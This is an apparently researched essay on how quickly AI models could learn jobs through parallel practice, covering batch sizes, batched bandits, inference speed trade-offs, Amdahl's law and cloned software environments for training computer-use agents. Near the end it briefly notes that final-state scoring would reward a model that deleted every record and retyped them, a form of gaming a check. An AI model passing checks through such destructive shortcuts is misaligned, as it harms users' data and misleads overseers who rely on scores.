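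Even with a single update per round, as in the August study, the larger batch needed 20 to 45 percent more attempts. The two studies used different models, data and targets, so it isn't clear why one found a penalty over a range where the other found none. Both used mathematics problems whose answers a program can check immediately. Neither measured how the critical batch size changes when a result depends on a committee or a customer.

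One of the October experiments suggests a practical compromise, which is to start with small batches and switch to large ones. The researchers began with 512 attempts per round and switched to 4,096 or 8,192 after about a quarter of the training. The model learned almost as well as with the best fixed batch size, even though it made three quarters of its attempts in large batches. This fits the earlier finding that a model needs frequent correction early in training and can use more parallel practice later.

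### A million copies and one update a day

Steinhardt assumed that very large batches waste little experience. Whether this is true depends on how often the developer updates the weights. Suppose a million copies check 60 million planning applications a day, as before, and the developer merges what they have learned every midnight. Each day's checks then form one round. If the task has the S_min of 1,000 assumed above, the copies need 1,000 days, or nearly three years, even though they do about 60 billion checks in that time.

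If the developer instead updated the weights every 24 minutes, after each copy had finished one application, the million copies would need 17 days and 10,000 copies would need 18. For this task, updating often helps far more than adding the other 990,000 copies.

The August study's results are more favourable, since the model reached its target in 15 rounds of 8,192 attempts, which would take about two weeks at one round a day. But having a million copies would contribute little to that speed, because about 550 copies, each making 60 attempts a day, could fill even the largest batch in the study. Steinhardt's claim holds best for a task like the full game of Dota, where the critical batch size is so large that a developer can use huge amounts of experience at once. It also holds if the copies learn many separate tasks, because each task then receives only a small part of the total experience.

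### Reusing old attempts

A developer who can collect results only once a day could still divide that day's 60 million attempts into thousands of batches and update the weights after each. This increases the number of updates but not the number of rounds, because the same version of the model made all the attempts. After the first update, the remaining attempts come from a slightly different model than the one being updated.

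Training can correct for part of the difference. For each token in an old attempt, it calculates

ratio = probability under the current weights / probability under the old weights

and multiplies the token's influence by this ratio. If the current model is half as likely to write a certain word, that word counts half as much. The correction becomes unreliable as the two models move apart. A phrasing that the current model prefers may hardly appear in the old attempts, so the few examples of it receive large weights and their accidents dominate the update.

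Developers therefore limit how far the ratio may go. In *Two Clocks*, a token stopped influencing the update once training had pushed its ratio below 0.8 or above 1.28. This limit removed only about 0.5 percent of the tokens in the larger batches, but those tokens would have produced a change more than half the size of the whole update. The limit therefore blocked much of the change that later updates could have made.

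Removing the limit did not help for long, because training collapsed after 30,000 to 50,000 attempts, whether the model made them in about ten rounds of 4,096 or about 80 rounds of 512. With the limit, it collapsed after about twice as many attempts in the smaller rounds and four times as many in the larger ones. *Two Clocks* attributes the failures to the weights' accumulated movement in one direction, so old data may not be the only cause. Loosening the limit instead of removing it made the model learn faster at first, but its performance later declined, and one of two runs collapsed.

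The October study made eight updates per round and mentions a widely used recipe that makes 16. If a developer could make 16 daily updates from old attempts, each as useful as one from fresh attempts, the 1,000 days in the example would shrink to about 63. This estimate is optimistic because later updates are usually less useful. Li and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman that tolerates older data better by separating two uses of the old model's probabilities.

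Some of what the copies record doesn't go out of date so quickly. The fact that the committee refused a nine-storey building beside a school remains true whichever model wrote the report. The office can use such records many times to train a model to predict votes, then have the model use those predictions to plan its reports. But old records can't show how the committee would react to something no copy has tried.

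### Choosing among known options

Some learning at work means finding out which of several known options is best. The planning office might have two standard letters to the highways engineers and want to know which gets more useful replies. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. They call it a batched bandit problem when the learner must choose a whole round of trials before seeing any of the results. Clinical trials often work this way, since doctors treat a group of patients together and use the results to design the next trial.

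The theory here is encouraging. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, studied how total regret, the reward lost to poor choices, depends on the number of rounds. For K options, T trials and M rounds, they proved that the lowest achievable regret in the worst case is of the order of

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

apart from factors that grow only with the logarithms of K and T. With one round the exponent is 1, so regret grows in proportion to the number of trials. With two rounds it is 2/3, with three 4/7, and with four 8/15. A learner that can adjust after every trial achieves an exponent of 1/2.

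For a million letters, T raised to these powers is a million for one round, 10,000 for two, about 2,700 for three, about 1,600 for four and 1,250 for five. For a learner that adjusts after every letter, it is 1,000. These numbers indicate only relative size because of the omitted factors, but five rounds already give nearly all the benefit of a million. For a trillion letters, the office would need only about one more round to come equally close.

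To achieve this, the learner tries every remaining option equally often in each round but the last, then drops those that have done clearly worse. In the last round it uses only the option with the best record. The rounds have to be very unequal in size. For three rounds and a million letters, the formula puts about 2,700 letters in the first round, about 136,000 in the second and the rest in the third. If the office made the rounds equal, it would send about 167,000 copies of the worse letter before looking at any replies.

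Gao and colleagues also proved that a learner gains little by choosing the size of each round after seeing the previous results. The problem is easier when the best option leads the others by some fixed margin. For that case, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method that keeps regret within a constant factor of a fully sequential learner's, using a number of rounds proportional to log T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) found that a limit on rounds hurts only when it is much lower than log T, as it often is in clinical practice.

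Parallel practice therefore works very well even when feedback is slow, provided the learner already has a list of options and the result of one trial doesn't depend on the trials before it. If replies took six months, five rounds would take two and a half years, whereas a million letters sent one after another would take half a million years. A lot of office work involves choices like these, such as which form to use or when to telephone. Learning to write a persuasive report is different, because nobody can list all the possible reports in advance.

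### Problems that need many rounds

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that parallel trials save no rounds. One such problem is convex optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. In each round, the learner picks points, measures the surface's height at each, and uses those heights to choose points for the next round. The surface may have thousands of dimensions, and in the difficult case it has sharp creases.

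Balkanski and Singer (2018) prove in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* that, in the worst case, a learner with many parallel trials per round gets no closer to the lowest point than a learner with one. The number of trials per round can be as large as any fixed power of the number of dimensions. In both cases, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The result holds when the number of rounds is at most roughly the cube root of the number of dimensions, which is about 100 rounds for a million dimensions, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

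The proof uses a surface defined by several blocks. The height at any point depends only on the block with the largest value there, and a larger amount is subtracted from each later block's value. Until the learner has worked out the first block, that block almost always hides the others. The second block then becomes visible and hides the rest, and so on, so the learner can't discover block ten before round ten, however many points it tries in the first nine rounds.

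A planning committee could create the same difficulty by naming only the most serious fault each time it rejects a proposal. If a thousand copies submitted a thousand versions, the committee might reject them all for lacking a flood survey. Once every version included a survey, it might reject them all for the building's height. If the proposal had ten such faults, with far too many possible remedies to guess, the copies would need about ten rounds of submissions.

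Balkanski and Singer call their contribution limited, because they found that Arkadi Nemirovski had published a similar result in 1994 for a different way of measuring distance. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) extends these limits to other kinds of space. All of these are worst-case results about surfaces that mathematicians designed to be difficult, and training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

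Other problems benefit much more from parallel trials. When the surface is a sum of many parts, as it is in ordinary training, machines can evaluate the parts at the same time. This makes each step faster or more accurate, but the steps must still happen in sequence. Another large class of problems involves choosing a set of items when each addition brings a smaller benefit. For these, researchers have reduced the number of rounds from about n, the number of items, to about the logarithm of n. For a thousand items, that means about ten rounds instead of a thousand.

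Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a task has many stages and a developer can send out a new version of the model only a few times. Suppose a task has 60 stages with ten possible actions at each. Only one action leads to the next stage, any other ends the attempt, and the result shows how far the attempt got. A copy of the model that guesses at random has a one in ten chance of passing a given stage and a one in a million chance of passing six in a row. If a million copies each try a different combination of six actions, one of them will pass six stages in the first round, but the chance that it also passes a seventh is at most one in ten.

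The million copies would pass six stages a round and finish in about ten rounds. A thousand copies would pass three stages a round and finish in about 20. Multiplying the number of copies by a thousand only halves the number of rounds, because the possible combinations multiply by ten at every stage. Useful hints at each stage would let the copies advance much faster. General knowledge provides many such hints, which is one reason a language model should need fewer rounds than a learner that starts from nothing.

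### Skills that build on one another

People meet the same obstacle when one skill depends on another. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of mathematics, where students learn multiplication before exponentiation, and both long before nonabelian cohomology, an advanced branch of algebra. If three copies of a beginner each studied one of these subjects for an hour and then combined what they had learned, the hour spent on cohomology would probably be wasted, because that copy wouldn't have understood enough for the others to use.

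The same difficulty can be measured in reinforcement learning. Before training began, Li and colleagues removed the problems that their model always solved and those that it never solved. When all eight of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, none scores better than the rest, so there is nothing to reinforce. More copies can help somewhat. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a million copies making one attempt each will find one solution on average, and training can reinforce it. But if the model first learns an easier skill that the problem depends on, its chance of success may rise to one in ten, and then a few dozen attempts are plenty.

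The speed of learning therefore depends on the longest chain of skills in which each requires the one before, rather than on the total number of skills. If a job has 40 skills but no chain is longer than five, copies can practise many skills in parallel and learn the job in about five stages, though each stage may still take many rounds. For example, a planner must know what the committee will accept before she can judge which concessions to ask a developer for, and she must be able to judge that before she can learn when to stop negotiating. While some copies learn these skills in order, others could learn to check drawings or write to the highways engineers.

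A language model that has read the textbooks still has to learn the tacit parts of these chains, and nobody has measured how long those parts are in ordinary jobs. Byrnes thought that copies of a machine that learned the way a brain does could probably fit thirty years of experience into less time, if they practised sufficiently different things and merged and split again often enough. He did not know how much time this would save.

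## Running each round of trial and error faster

When a learner has to master skills in a fixed order, extra copies save little time, so the developer has to shorten each round instead. In each round, producing the attempt and updating the weights depend mainly on computers. Language models already write much faster than people type, and companies sell versions that write faster still. How much this shortens a round depends on what else the model has to wait for.

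### How fast models write

Steinhardt puts human thought at 500 tokens a minute, or about eight a second. The table compares several models from 2026 with that rate.

| Model | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 52.8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78.1 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 130 | 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | up to 90 |
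| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | more than 1,000 | more than 120 |

The standard speeds come from two DeepLearning.AI articles, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Opus 5 is no faster than its predecessors. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 49.6 to 54.1 tokens a second for the older Opus 4.5, depending on whose computers ran it. The two highest speeds are OpenAI's own claims, from *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) and *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026). Both models run on Cerebras chips, which are the size of a whole silicon wafer and have memory right beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Codex-Spark is also a smaller model, which makes it easier to run quickly.

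A planning report of 1,500 words is about 2,000 tokens. Someone typing 60 words a minute without a pause would take 25 minutes to write it. Opus 5 would take 38 seconds, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode would take less than three seconds. But models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning ran to 20,000 tokens, it would take Opus 5 another six minutes and Sol another 27 seconds.

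The comparison with thinking is less certain than the one with typing. The higher estimate of human thinking speed is 4,200 words a minute, or about 93 tokens a second. If that is right, Opus 5 at its standard speed generates tokens more slowly than a person thinks, and Sol at its fastest is only eight times as fast as a person.

In 2023 Steinhardt expected the models of 2030 to run at about five times human thinking speed, because he saw little practical benefit in going much faster. By his measure, standard services had passed that speed by 2026. Demand for speed had grown in the meantime. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, ten tokens a second was enough when a person was reading the output, but not once models began to reason at length and work through many steps on their own.

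Extra speed costs more, though the premium has fallen. When Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it charged six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Claude* (2026). For Opus 5, the model marketplace OpenRouter lists fast mode at $50 per million output tokens, twice the standard price, in *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*. At these rates, an hour of continuous writing costs about $4.75 at standard speed and $24 in fast mode. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the fast version as the same model with the same capabilities, so a copy practising in fast mode should learn just as much from each attempt.

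### Why one copy has a speed limit

A language model produces its output one token at a time. It calculates each token from the text before it, so it can't start on one token until it has finished the previous one. The calculation for each token also has to go through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a large table of weights, called a matrix, and passes the result to the next layer. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, needs about 160 of these multiplications in a row for every token.

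Before each multiplication, the chip has to read the weights from its memory, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. Steinhardt worked through an example in *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), using a small network of 16 matrices with half a gigabyte of weights. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI at the time, takes 330 microseconds (millionths of a second) to read those weights and 1.6 microseconds to do the calculation, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

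Companies avoid most of this waste by serving many conversations together. If the chip handles 256 tokens from 256 conversations at once, it reads each weight once and uses it 256 times. The step then takes about 400 microseconds, so running the other 255 copies of the model adds only about a fifth to the time, though it doesn't speed up any single copy.

The company can speed up a single copy by dividing each matrix among several chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. In Steinhardt's example, four chips cut the time for one matrix from 25 microseconds to about six. But the chips have to exchange results after every multiplication. As the company adds chips, each has less work to do between exchanges, so the exchanges take up a larger share of the time.

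### Trading copies for speed

Steinhardt derived a simple rule for how many copies a company must give up to make the remaining ones faster. Suppose each chip holds an m × m block of a matrix and handles b tokens at once. The amount of arithmetic is proportional to m × m × b. The chip also has to move the block itself, which is proportional to m × m, and the numbers going in and out, which are proportional to m × b. At the most efficient setting, m and b are just large enough that moving the data takes as long as doing the arithmetic.

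Now divide both m and b by some number k. Each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do but only k² times less data to move, so moving data now sets the pace and each step is k² times as fast. The chips do arithmetic for only 1/k of the time, which cuts the total output to 1/k of what it was. Since each copy now produces k² times as much, the company can run only 1/k³ as many copies:

speed of each copy: × k²

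total output of all copies: ÷ k

number of copies: ÷ k³

With k = 5, the company can replace 125 copies with one copy that runs 25 times as fast. If each of the 125 worked at five times human speed, the one copy works at 125 times human speed, but the company's machines do only a fifth as much work in total.

Steinhardt originally got this calculation wrong in his forecast for 2030. He started with 1.8 million copies at five times human speed and claimed that the company could instead run 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. He had divided the number of copies by k instead of k³, which made total output five times larger when it should have been five times smaller. Dividing by k³, which is 125 here, leaves 14,400 copies. A commenter credited Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, with noticing the error, and Steinhardt accepted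 the correction.

Even the figure of 14,400 is based on more hardware than the forecast's other estimate. In that estimate, the company's training computers could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, 300,000 at five times human speed, or 2,400 at 125 times human speed.

The rule also leaves out latency, the short delay before a chip can start an operation or pass on a result, however small the job. Steinhardt knew that latency would eventually limit speed, and he put the delay at one or two microseconds per multiplication. Including it, he estimated that Chinchilla could produce a token in about 0.7 milliseconds, or roughly 1,400 tokens a second. Epoch AI finds that latency becomes a limit at much lower speeds. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, one standard method of combining the chips' results takes at least 30 microseconds, even for a single byte. If a model needed 160 such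 exchanges per token, they alone would take 4.8 milliseconds and limit the model to about 200 tokens a second.

Measured losses of output can be much larger than the rule predicts. SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA* describes a configuration in which raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Output fell about thirtyfold for a tenfold gain in speed, while the rule predicts a fall of about threefold. Each fast copy therefore took the place of about 300 slow ones, instead of the predicted 34. This is a single configuration, and chips designed for low latency should do better.

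Faster memory will speed models up only gradually. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a model's speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory), so doubling the speed would take eight times the bandwidth. Speed also falls with the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large runs half as fast.

Software can reduce some of the waiting. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. Because the large model reads its weights once for several tokens, this can double the speed without making the answers worse. Using fewer tokens also saves time, since a model that needs half as many finishes in half the time on the same chips. The essayist Gwern suggests this approach in *LLMs can be faster*. Developers could train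 models to reason more tersely or without writing out every step, or they could run several short chains of reasoning in parallel and keep the best.

### Waiting within a task

A faster model saves time only on the parts of a task that it does itself. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction w of the original time goes on waiting for other things, and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

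overall speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Suppose a programming task takes a person eight hours. She spends six of them thinking and typing, and two waiting for the computer to build the program, for tests to run and for colleagues to answer questions. A model that thinks and types 50 times as fast does the six hours of work in 7.2 minutes, but it still waits two hours. It finishes in 2.12 hours, which is less than four times as fast as the person, and no model could finish in under two hours with the same waits.

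At six times human speed, roughly Opus 5's standard rate, the same task takes three hours. Raising the speed to 90 times human speed saves another 56 minutes, and an infinitely fast model would save only four minutes more. At that point, making the tests faster would shorten each round more than speeding up the model. Halving the waiting time would cut the total for a model working at 50 times human speed from 2.12 hours to 1.12.

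The speed-up depends heavily on w, the share of the original time spent waiting. If w is a tenth, a fast enough model can approach a tenfold speed-up, but if it is half, the limit is twofold. Programmers can reduce w by running tests in parallel or by testing only the part they have changed. Gwern also suggests that a model waiting for a person's answer could work out in advance what to do for each of the likeliest replies. This saves time only when one of the guesses is right and the work didn't depend on a detail that the guess missed.

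Waiting for colleagues takes up a larger share of a model's time as the model gets faster. Steinhardt made a very rough guess that a model in 2030 could do several days' worth of human work before a person had to reset or redirect it. If that means three eight-hour days, a copy running at five times human speed would need help about every five hours, and one running at 125 times human speed would need it about every 12 minutes. If its supervisor took half an hour to reply, the faster copy would spend nearly three quarters of its time waiting.

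### The shortest possible update

Updating the weights also takes a certain minimum time, however many chips a developer uses. A training step runs through the network forward to calculate its predictions, then backward to work out how each weight should change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, analysed a simplified model in which each of L blocks contains two matrices. The step then involves at least 2L multiplications forward and 2L backward, and each has to wait for the one before it. If t is the shortest time in which the chips can do one multiplication and pass on the result, then

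minimum time per update = 4 × L × t

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on an A100 chip. They doubled this to 9 microseconds to allow for communication between chips. The minimum for a model with 100 blocks is therefore 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. They think latency might fall by a factor of ten at most without a fundamentally different technology, which would reduce the minimum to 0.36 milliseconds.

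A thousand updates in a row at 3.6 milliseconds each take less than four seconds, and a million take an hour. Real updates take longer because the chips also have to process a lot of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a typical multiplication in training a large model takes one to ten milliseconds, so an update with 400 of them in a row takes between 0.4 and 4 seconds. A thousand such updates would take between seven minutes and a little over an hour, or longer if the developer had to process each batch in several portions.

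The minimum matters most when developers train ever larger models on text. A larger model needs more text and, unless the critical batch size grows as quickly, more updates in a row. Larger models also usually have more layers, which makes each update slower. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that these delays rule out any three-month training run with more than about 2 × 10³¹ arithmetic operations, over 100,000 times as many as in the largest run when they wrote. Their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because small changes in their assumptions have large effects.

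Learning a job should need far fewer updates than that, and making the attempts will usually take up most of each round. Suppose practice takes 1,000 rounds, each attempt requires 20,000 tokens, and each update takes four seconds. At Opus 5's standard speed, writing the attempts takes 105 hours in total, and the updates add just over an hour. At 750 tokens a second, the writing takes 7.4 hours, and the total falls from 106 hours to 8.5, not counting any time for feedback.

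If training waits for every attempt to finish, a round also lasts as long as its slowest attempt. If one attempt in a thousand runs to 200,000 tokens, a round of a thousand attempts will more often than not include at least one that long, and take ten times as long as it otherwise would. The developer can cut off long attempts, but these may come from the hardest cases, where the model has the most to learn. Alternatively, training can continue without the unfinished attempts and use them in a later round, though they will then come from a slightly older version of the model.

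### When speed is worth more than copies

A developer can use Steinhardt's rule to calculate when to give up copies for speed. In the earlier example, checking planning applications took at least 1,000 rounds to learn and had a critical batch size of 1,000. The table shows what happens if the planning office starts with 100,000 copies, each taking 24 minutes per application, and exchanges them for fewer, faster ones. It assumes that the whole 24 minutes is computing time and that feedback and updates take none.

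| Arrangement | Rounds | Minutes per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies at the original speed | 1,010 | 24 | 17 days |
| 800 copies, 25 times as fast (Steinhardt's rule) | 2,250 | 0.96 | 1.5 days |
| 326 copies, 10.4 times as fast (SemiAnalysis' figures) | 4,070 | 2.3 | 6.5 days |

A round of 100,000 attempts is far above the critical batch size, so the office can do without most of its copies. With fewer copies, it needs more than twice as many rounds, but each round is so much shorter that learning takes a day and a half instead of 17 days. Even with the much worse trade-off that SemiAnalysis found, the office saves more than ten days.

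An office with only 1,000 copies should not make the same trade. It would end up with eight copies running 25 times as fast, and those would need 126,000 rounds and 84 days. The original thousand would take 33 days. In general, if the office starts with N copies and applies Steinhardt's rule,

time = S_min × (1 + k³ × B_crit/N) × (original time per round)/k²

Learning time is shortest when the number of copies left, N/k³, is half the critical batch size. An office with many more copies than that would learn faster by exchanging some for speed. For a task with a critical batch size in the millions, even a large company may do better with more copies than with faster ones.

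Waiting reduces the benefit here too. If looking up records in an outside database took six of the 24 minutes, and a faster model didn't speed up those lookups, each round for the 800 copies would last 6.72 minutes instead of 0.96. Learning would take ten and a half days instead of one and a half, and almost all of that time would be spent waiting for the database.

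## Where the practice takes place

Where a learner practices affects how long it waits for feedback and how freely it can experiment. The planning office could avoid most of the wait for the outside database by giving each copy of the model its own copy of the records. The model could then delete a file and learn what happens next, and a program would restore the records before the next attempt. On the live system, the same mistake could lose a resident's application.

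A task is easy to practise in bulk when a program can reset it to the same starting point after every attempt, many attempts can run side by side without affecting one another, each attempt uses few resources, and a program can score the result. Checking applications for completeness meets all four conditions once somebody has recorded the right answers for a few thousand old applications. Persuading the committee meets almost none of them, because there is only one committee, its members remember last month's report, each meeting takes up their evening, and the vote comes months after the work.

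Resetting matters because of the way training compares attempts. The Qwen Team and XLANG Lab (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, describe a version of the usual method, which they used to train a model to operate a computer with mouse and keyboard. Several copies attempt the same task from the same starting point, and training then calculates a value called the advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

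If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A negative advantage makes the model less likely to repeat what it did.

All eight copies had the same case, so the two successes can't be due to an easier case. If every copy had a different case, some would succeed because theirs were easier. Suppose differences between cases add nine times as much variance to the scores as differences between attempts at a single case. The developer would then need about ten times as many attempts to measure the effect of a choice as precisely. Live work usually has this problem, because no two planning applications are the same and the office decides each one only once.

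### Games and simulated robots

Board games fully meet all four conditions, since the rules are the whole environment and a computer can apply them millions of times an hour. In *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*, Forbus (2021) says a person would have to live about 6,800 years to get as much exposure to Go as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players. He takes this as a sign that such programs learn inefficiently, and points out that a human assistant can learn a routine office task without hundreds of examples. But the inefficiency did little harm in Go, because the computer could quickly play more games. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero and OpenAI's Dota players also relied on games that computers could run in large numbers.

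For a robot, the developer has to write the simulator, and it will differ from the real world in ways that matter. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn objects in its fingers, and randomly varied the simulated friction, weights and sizes in the hope that the real hand would behave like one more variation. Varying the simulation this way only protects against differences the developer has thought of.

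Forbus explains that a neural network usually gives reasonable results for inputs close to those it trained on, but can be wrong in arbitrary ways on unfamiliar ones. For example, a few small patches on a stop sign can make a network read it as a speed limit sign. A learner may therefore have thousands of years of experience in a simulator and still fail when it meets something the simulator left out.

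### Checkable but not repeatable

Models learned to program much faster than they learned to use ordinary websites and applications, even though office work on a computer also takes place in software. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) finds this puzzling, since a program can easily check whether an order went through or a tax return reached the tax office. His explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it repeatedly from an identical starting point.

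To let a thousand agents practise programming, a developer puts a software project in a container, a sealed package of files and programs, and gives each agent a copy. But they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would notice and block them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates, report that Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most other AI agents from its site.

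Even a website more open to AI systems would be a poor place to practise. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUA-Gym* that developers can't set a real site to a chosen starting point, inspect its records or restore them afterwards. Logins and request limits also hinder practice.

Patel thinks repetition matters because models learn so little from each training example, about a millionth as much as a person by his estimate. He doesn't say how he arrived at that number, and it can't hold for every skill. He also mentions other possible reasons for the slow progress in computer use. Models have trained on fewer good examples of screens than of text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens of the context window. The slow progress is therefore weak evidence for his explanation. A better test is whether models improve quickly once developers make computer use repeatable,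 as several groups did in 2026.

### Cloned websites and office software

The obvious solution is to build a copy of the website. Barber and Denain's interviewees mention clones of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, which financial traders use. A simple replica of a website costs around $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product, such as the messaging service Slack, costs around $300,000. Each task, with its instructions and scoring program, costs another $200 to $2,000, and a developer spends about $2,400 on computation per task during training.

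Suppose a developer buys a simple replica of a website with 300 tasks at $1,000 each. The tasks cost $300,000 and the computation costs $720,000. The website accounts for only 2 percent of the total, but a bad one can waste the other 98 percent. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many companies have an AI quickly build a buggy website, which is useless for training.

Wang, Lu and colleagues used AI agents to build 94 working replicas of web applications. One agent researches the real product and writes a specification, a second writes the program, and a third clicks on every button and reports whatever doesn't match. The second agent makes corrections until the third finds nothing wrong. Developers can change an application's starting state, so the same mail program might open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. Thousands of copies of an AI system can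 also use the same application at once without seeing each other's changes.

Scoring needed more care, because an agent that both prepared a task and wrote its scoring program tended to check whether the learner had followed the agent's own procedure. The researchers therefore gave the two jobs to separate agents. One built the starting state and a correctly finished state, and the other wrote the scoring program from the task description and those two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. This produced 32,112 tasks in 110 environments, 16 of which were ordinary desktop applications.

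Practice on a sample of these tasks raised a smaller model's score on OSWorld-Verified, a test in real desktop software, from 54.5 to 62.1 percent, and a larger model's from 62.2 to 72.6 percent. Both models had first been trained to imitate successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but imitation alone left the smaller one at about 53 percent, so its gain came from practice. On WebArena, a test on cloned websites that the models hadn't seen, the smaller model gained only 3.7 points and the larger one 2.0.

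The variety of tasks mattered as well as the amount of practice. With 1,400 or 3,000 tasks to practise on, the smaller model's score levelled off not far above its starting point, but with 12,000 it was still rising. The effect of software variety is harder to judge. In a separate experiment with imitation alone, increasing the number of applications from 10 to 80 helped modestly, and doubling the number of recorded attempts helped much more. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that more attempts can't replace more applications, but they didn't test the larger number of attempts with only ten applications.

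Through practice, the model also learned to issue several actions at once when it didn't need to look at the screen in between, such as opening a menu, choosing "export" and selecting a file type. This made its attempts 33 to 45 percent shorter with no loss of performance, which reduces the time spent acting in every later round.

Other groups have simulated more of the office. *SoftwareGym* (2026) describes 182 artificial desktop applications. A model trained on recorded attempts at tasks in these applications improved from 41 to 57 percent on OSWorld, an earlier version of the desktop test. These scores count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The training data included nothing from the applications in the test.

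In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents create whole personal computers for invented people, adding emails, files and purchases one simulated day at a time. They had a mixture of agents attempt each task six times, three of them with a hint, to make sure it was possible but not too easy. The 341 tasks they kept can take more than 100 steps, and GPT-6 Astra solved only about 60 percent of them. Two smaller models that practised only on these computers improved on all eight outside tests, so their skills carried over to software they had not practised on.

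The largest of these efforts is Qwen-CUA. Its developers could run tens of thousands of simulated computers at once, on nearly 100,000 virtual processors, and had about 40,000 tasks whose results a program could check. The model scored 86.2 percent on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark, compared with 73.3 percent for the general-purpose Qwen3.7.

Large-scale practice explains only part of that difference. In the last phase of reinforcement learning, the model's score on a separate set of tasks rose from 73.4 to 77.0 percent over 800 updates and then fell slightly. The developers had already trained the model on recordings of people at work, partly because professional software requires knowledge that a model rarely discovers through trial and error alone. For example, an engineer's drawing program has too many possible actions for a beginner to produce a finished design by chance.

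### How well the skills hold up in long tasks

Qwen-CUA still did poorly on OSWorld 2.0, a test of longer office work. According to Epoch AI, the test's 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours and have many checkpoints. The model completed 18.5 percent of the tasks in full, up from 2.5 percent for Qwen3.7, and scored 48.4 percent with partial credit. A larger version with more than a trillion weights completed 21.2 percent in full and scored 53.3 percent with partial credit.

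The two scores can differ greatly because a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. If a task has n checkpoints and the model passes each independently with probability p, then

chance of full completion = pⁿ

With ten checkpoints and p = 0.85, the model earns 85 percent of the credit but completes only 20 percent of the tasks. At 53 percent of the credit, it would complete fewer than one task in 500. The larger Qwen model completed one in five, which means that it could do some of the work reliably and that its failures were concentrated in tasks it could hardly do at all.

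Newer models do better on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent and takes about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7 percent and takes about 75 minutes. These scores probably include credit for partly completed tasks, since they are far above other models' full-completion rates. A round of practice on such tasks would take roughly half as long with Astra as with Sol.

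*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, November 2026) compared models with people on 300 tasks across six kinds of system. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest among the models, at 68.5 percent, while people scored 77.3 percent. The best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all beat people on Linux, but the highest model score was 25.6 points below the human score on macOS and 33.5 points below it on iPhones.

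This pattern fits Patel's explanation, because a developer can run Linux on any number of rented machines, while Apple's systems require Apple hardware. It doesn't prove the explanation, since phones also have awkward controls such as spinning date wheels, and models may have seen fewer examples of Apple software. The test may also overstate the models' ability, because 180 of the tasks use applications that the researchers built to replace commercial services they couldn't control.

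Still, the 2026 results support Patel's main point. Models got better at using computers when developers could reset and copy the software they practiced on, as he had expected would happen once AI became good enough to build the clones. The remaining doubt is about what the clones omit, which Wang, Lu and colleagues list as login procedures, connections to other companies' services, network delays and rare server failures. Their scoring programs also check only the final state, so a model that deleted every record and retyped them all correctly would earn the same score as one that corrected a single entry.

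### Work with slow or single results

A clone can't supply the outcome of a court case. Patel gives litigation, building a business, trading in financial markets and winning an election as examples of work that has to be attempted in the real world and may take months or years to produce a result. A campaign manager whose candidate wins can't rerun the election a thousand times, changing one speech each time, to find out which speech mattered. Conditions also change while she learns, so a lesson from one election may be wrong by the next.

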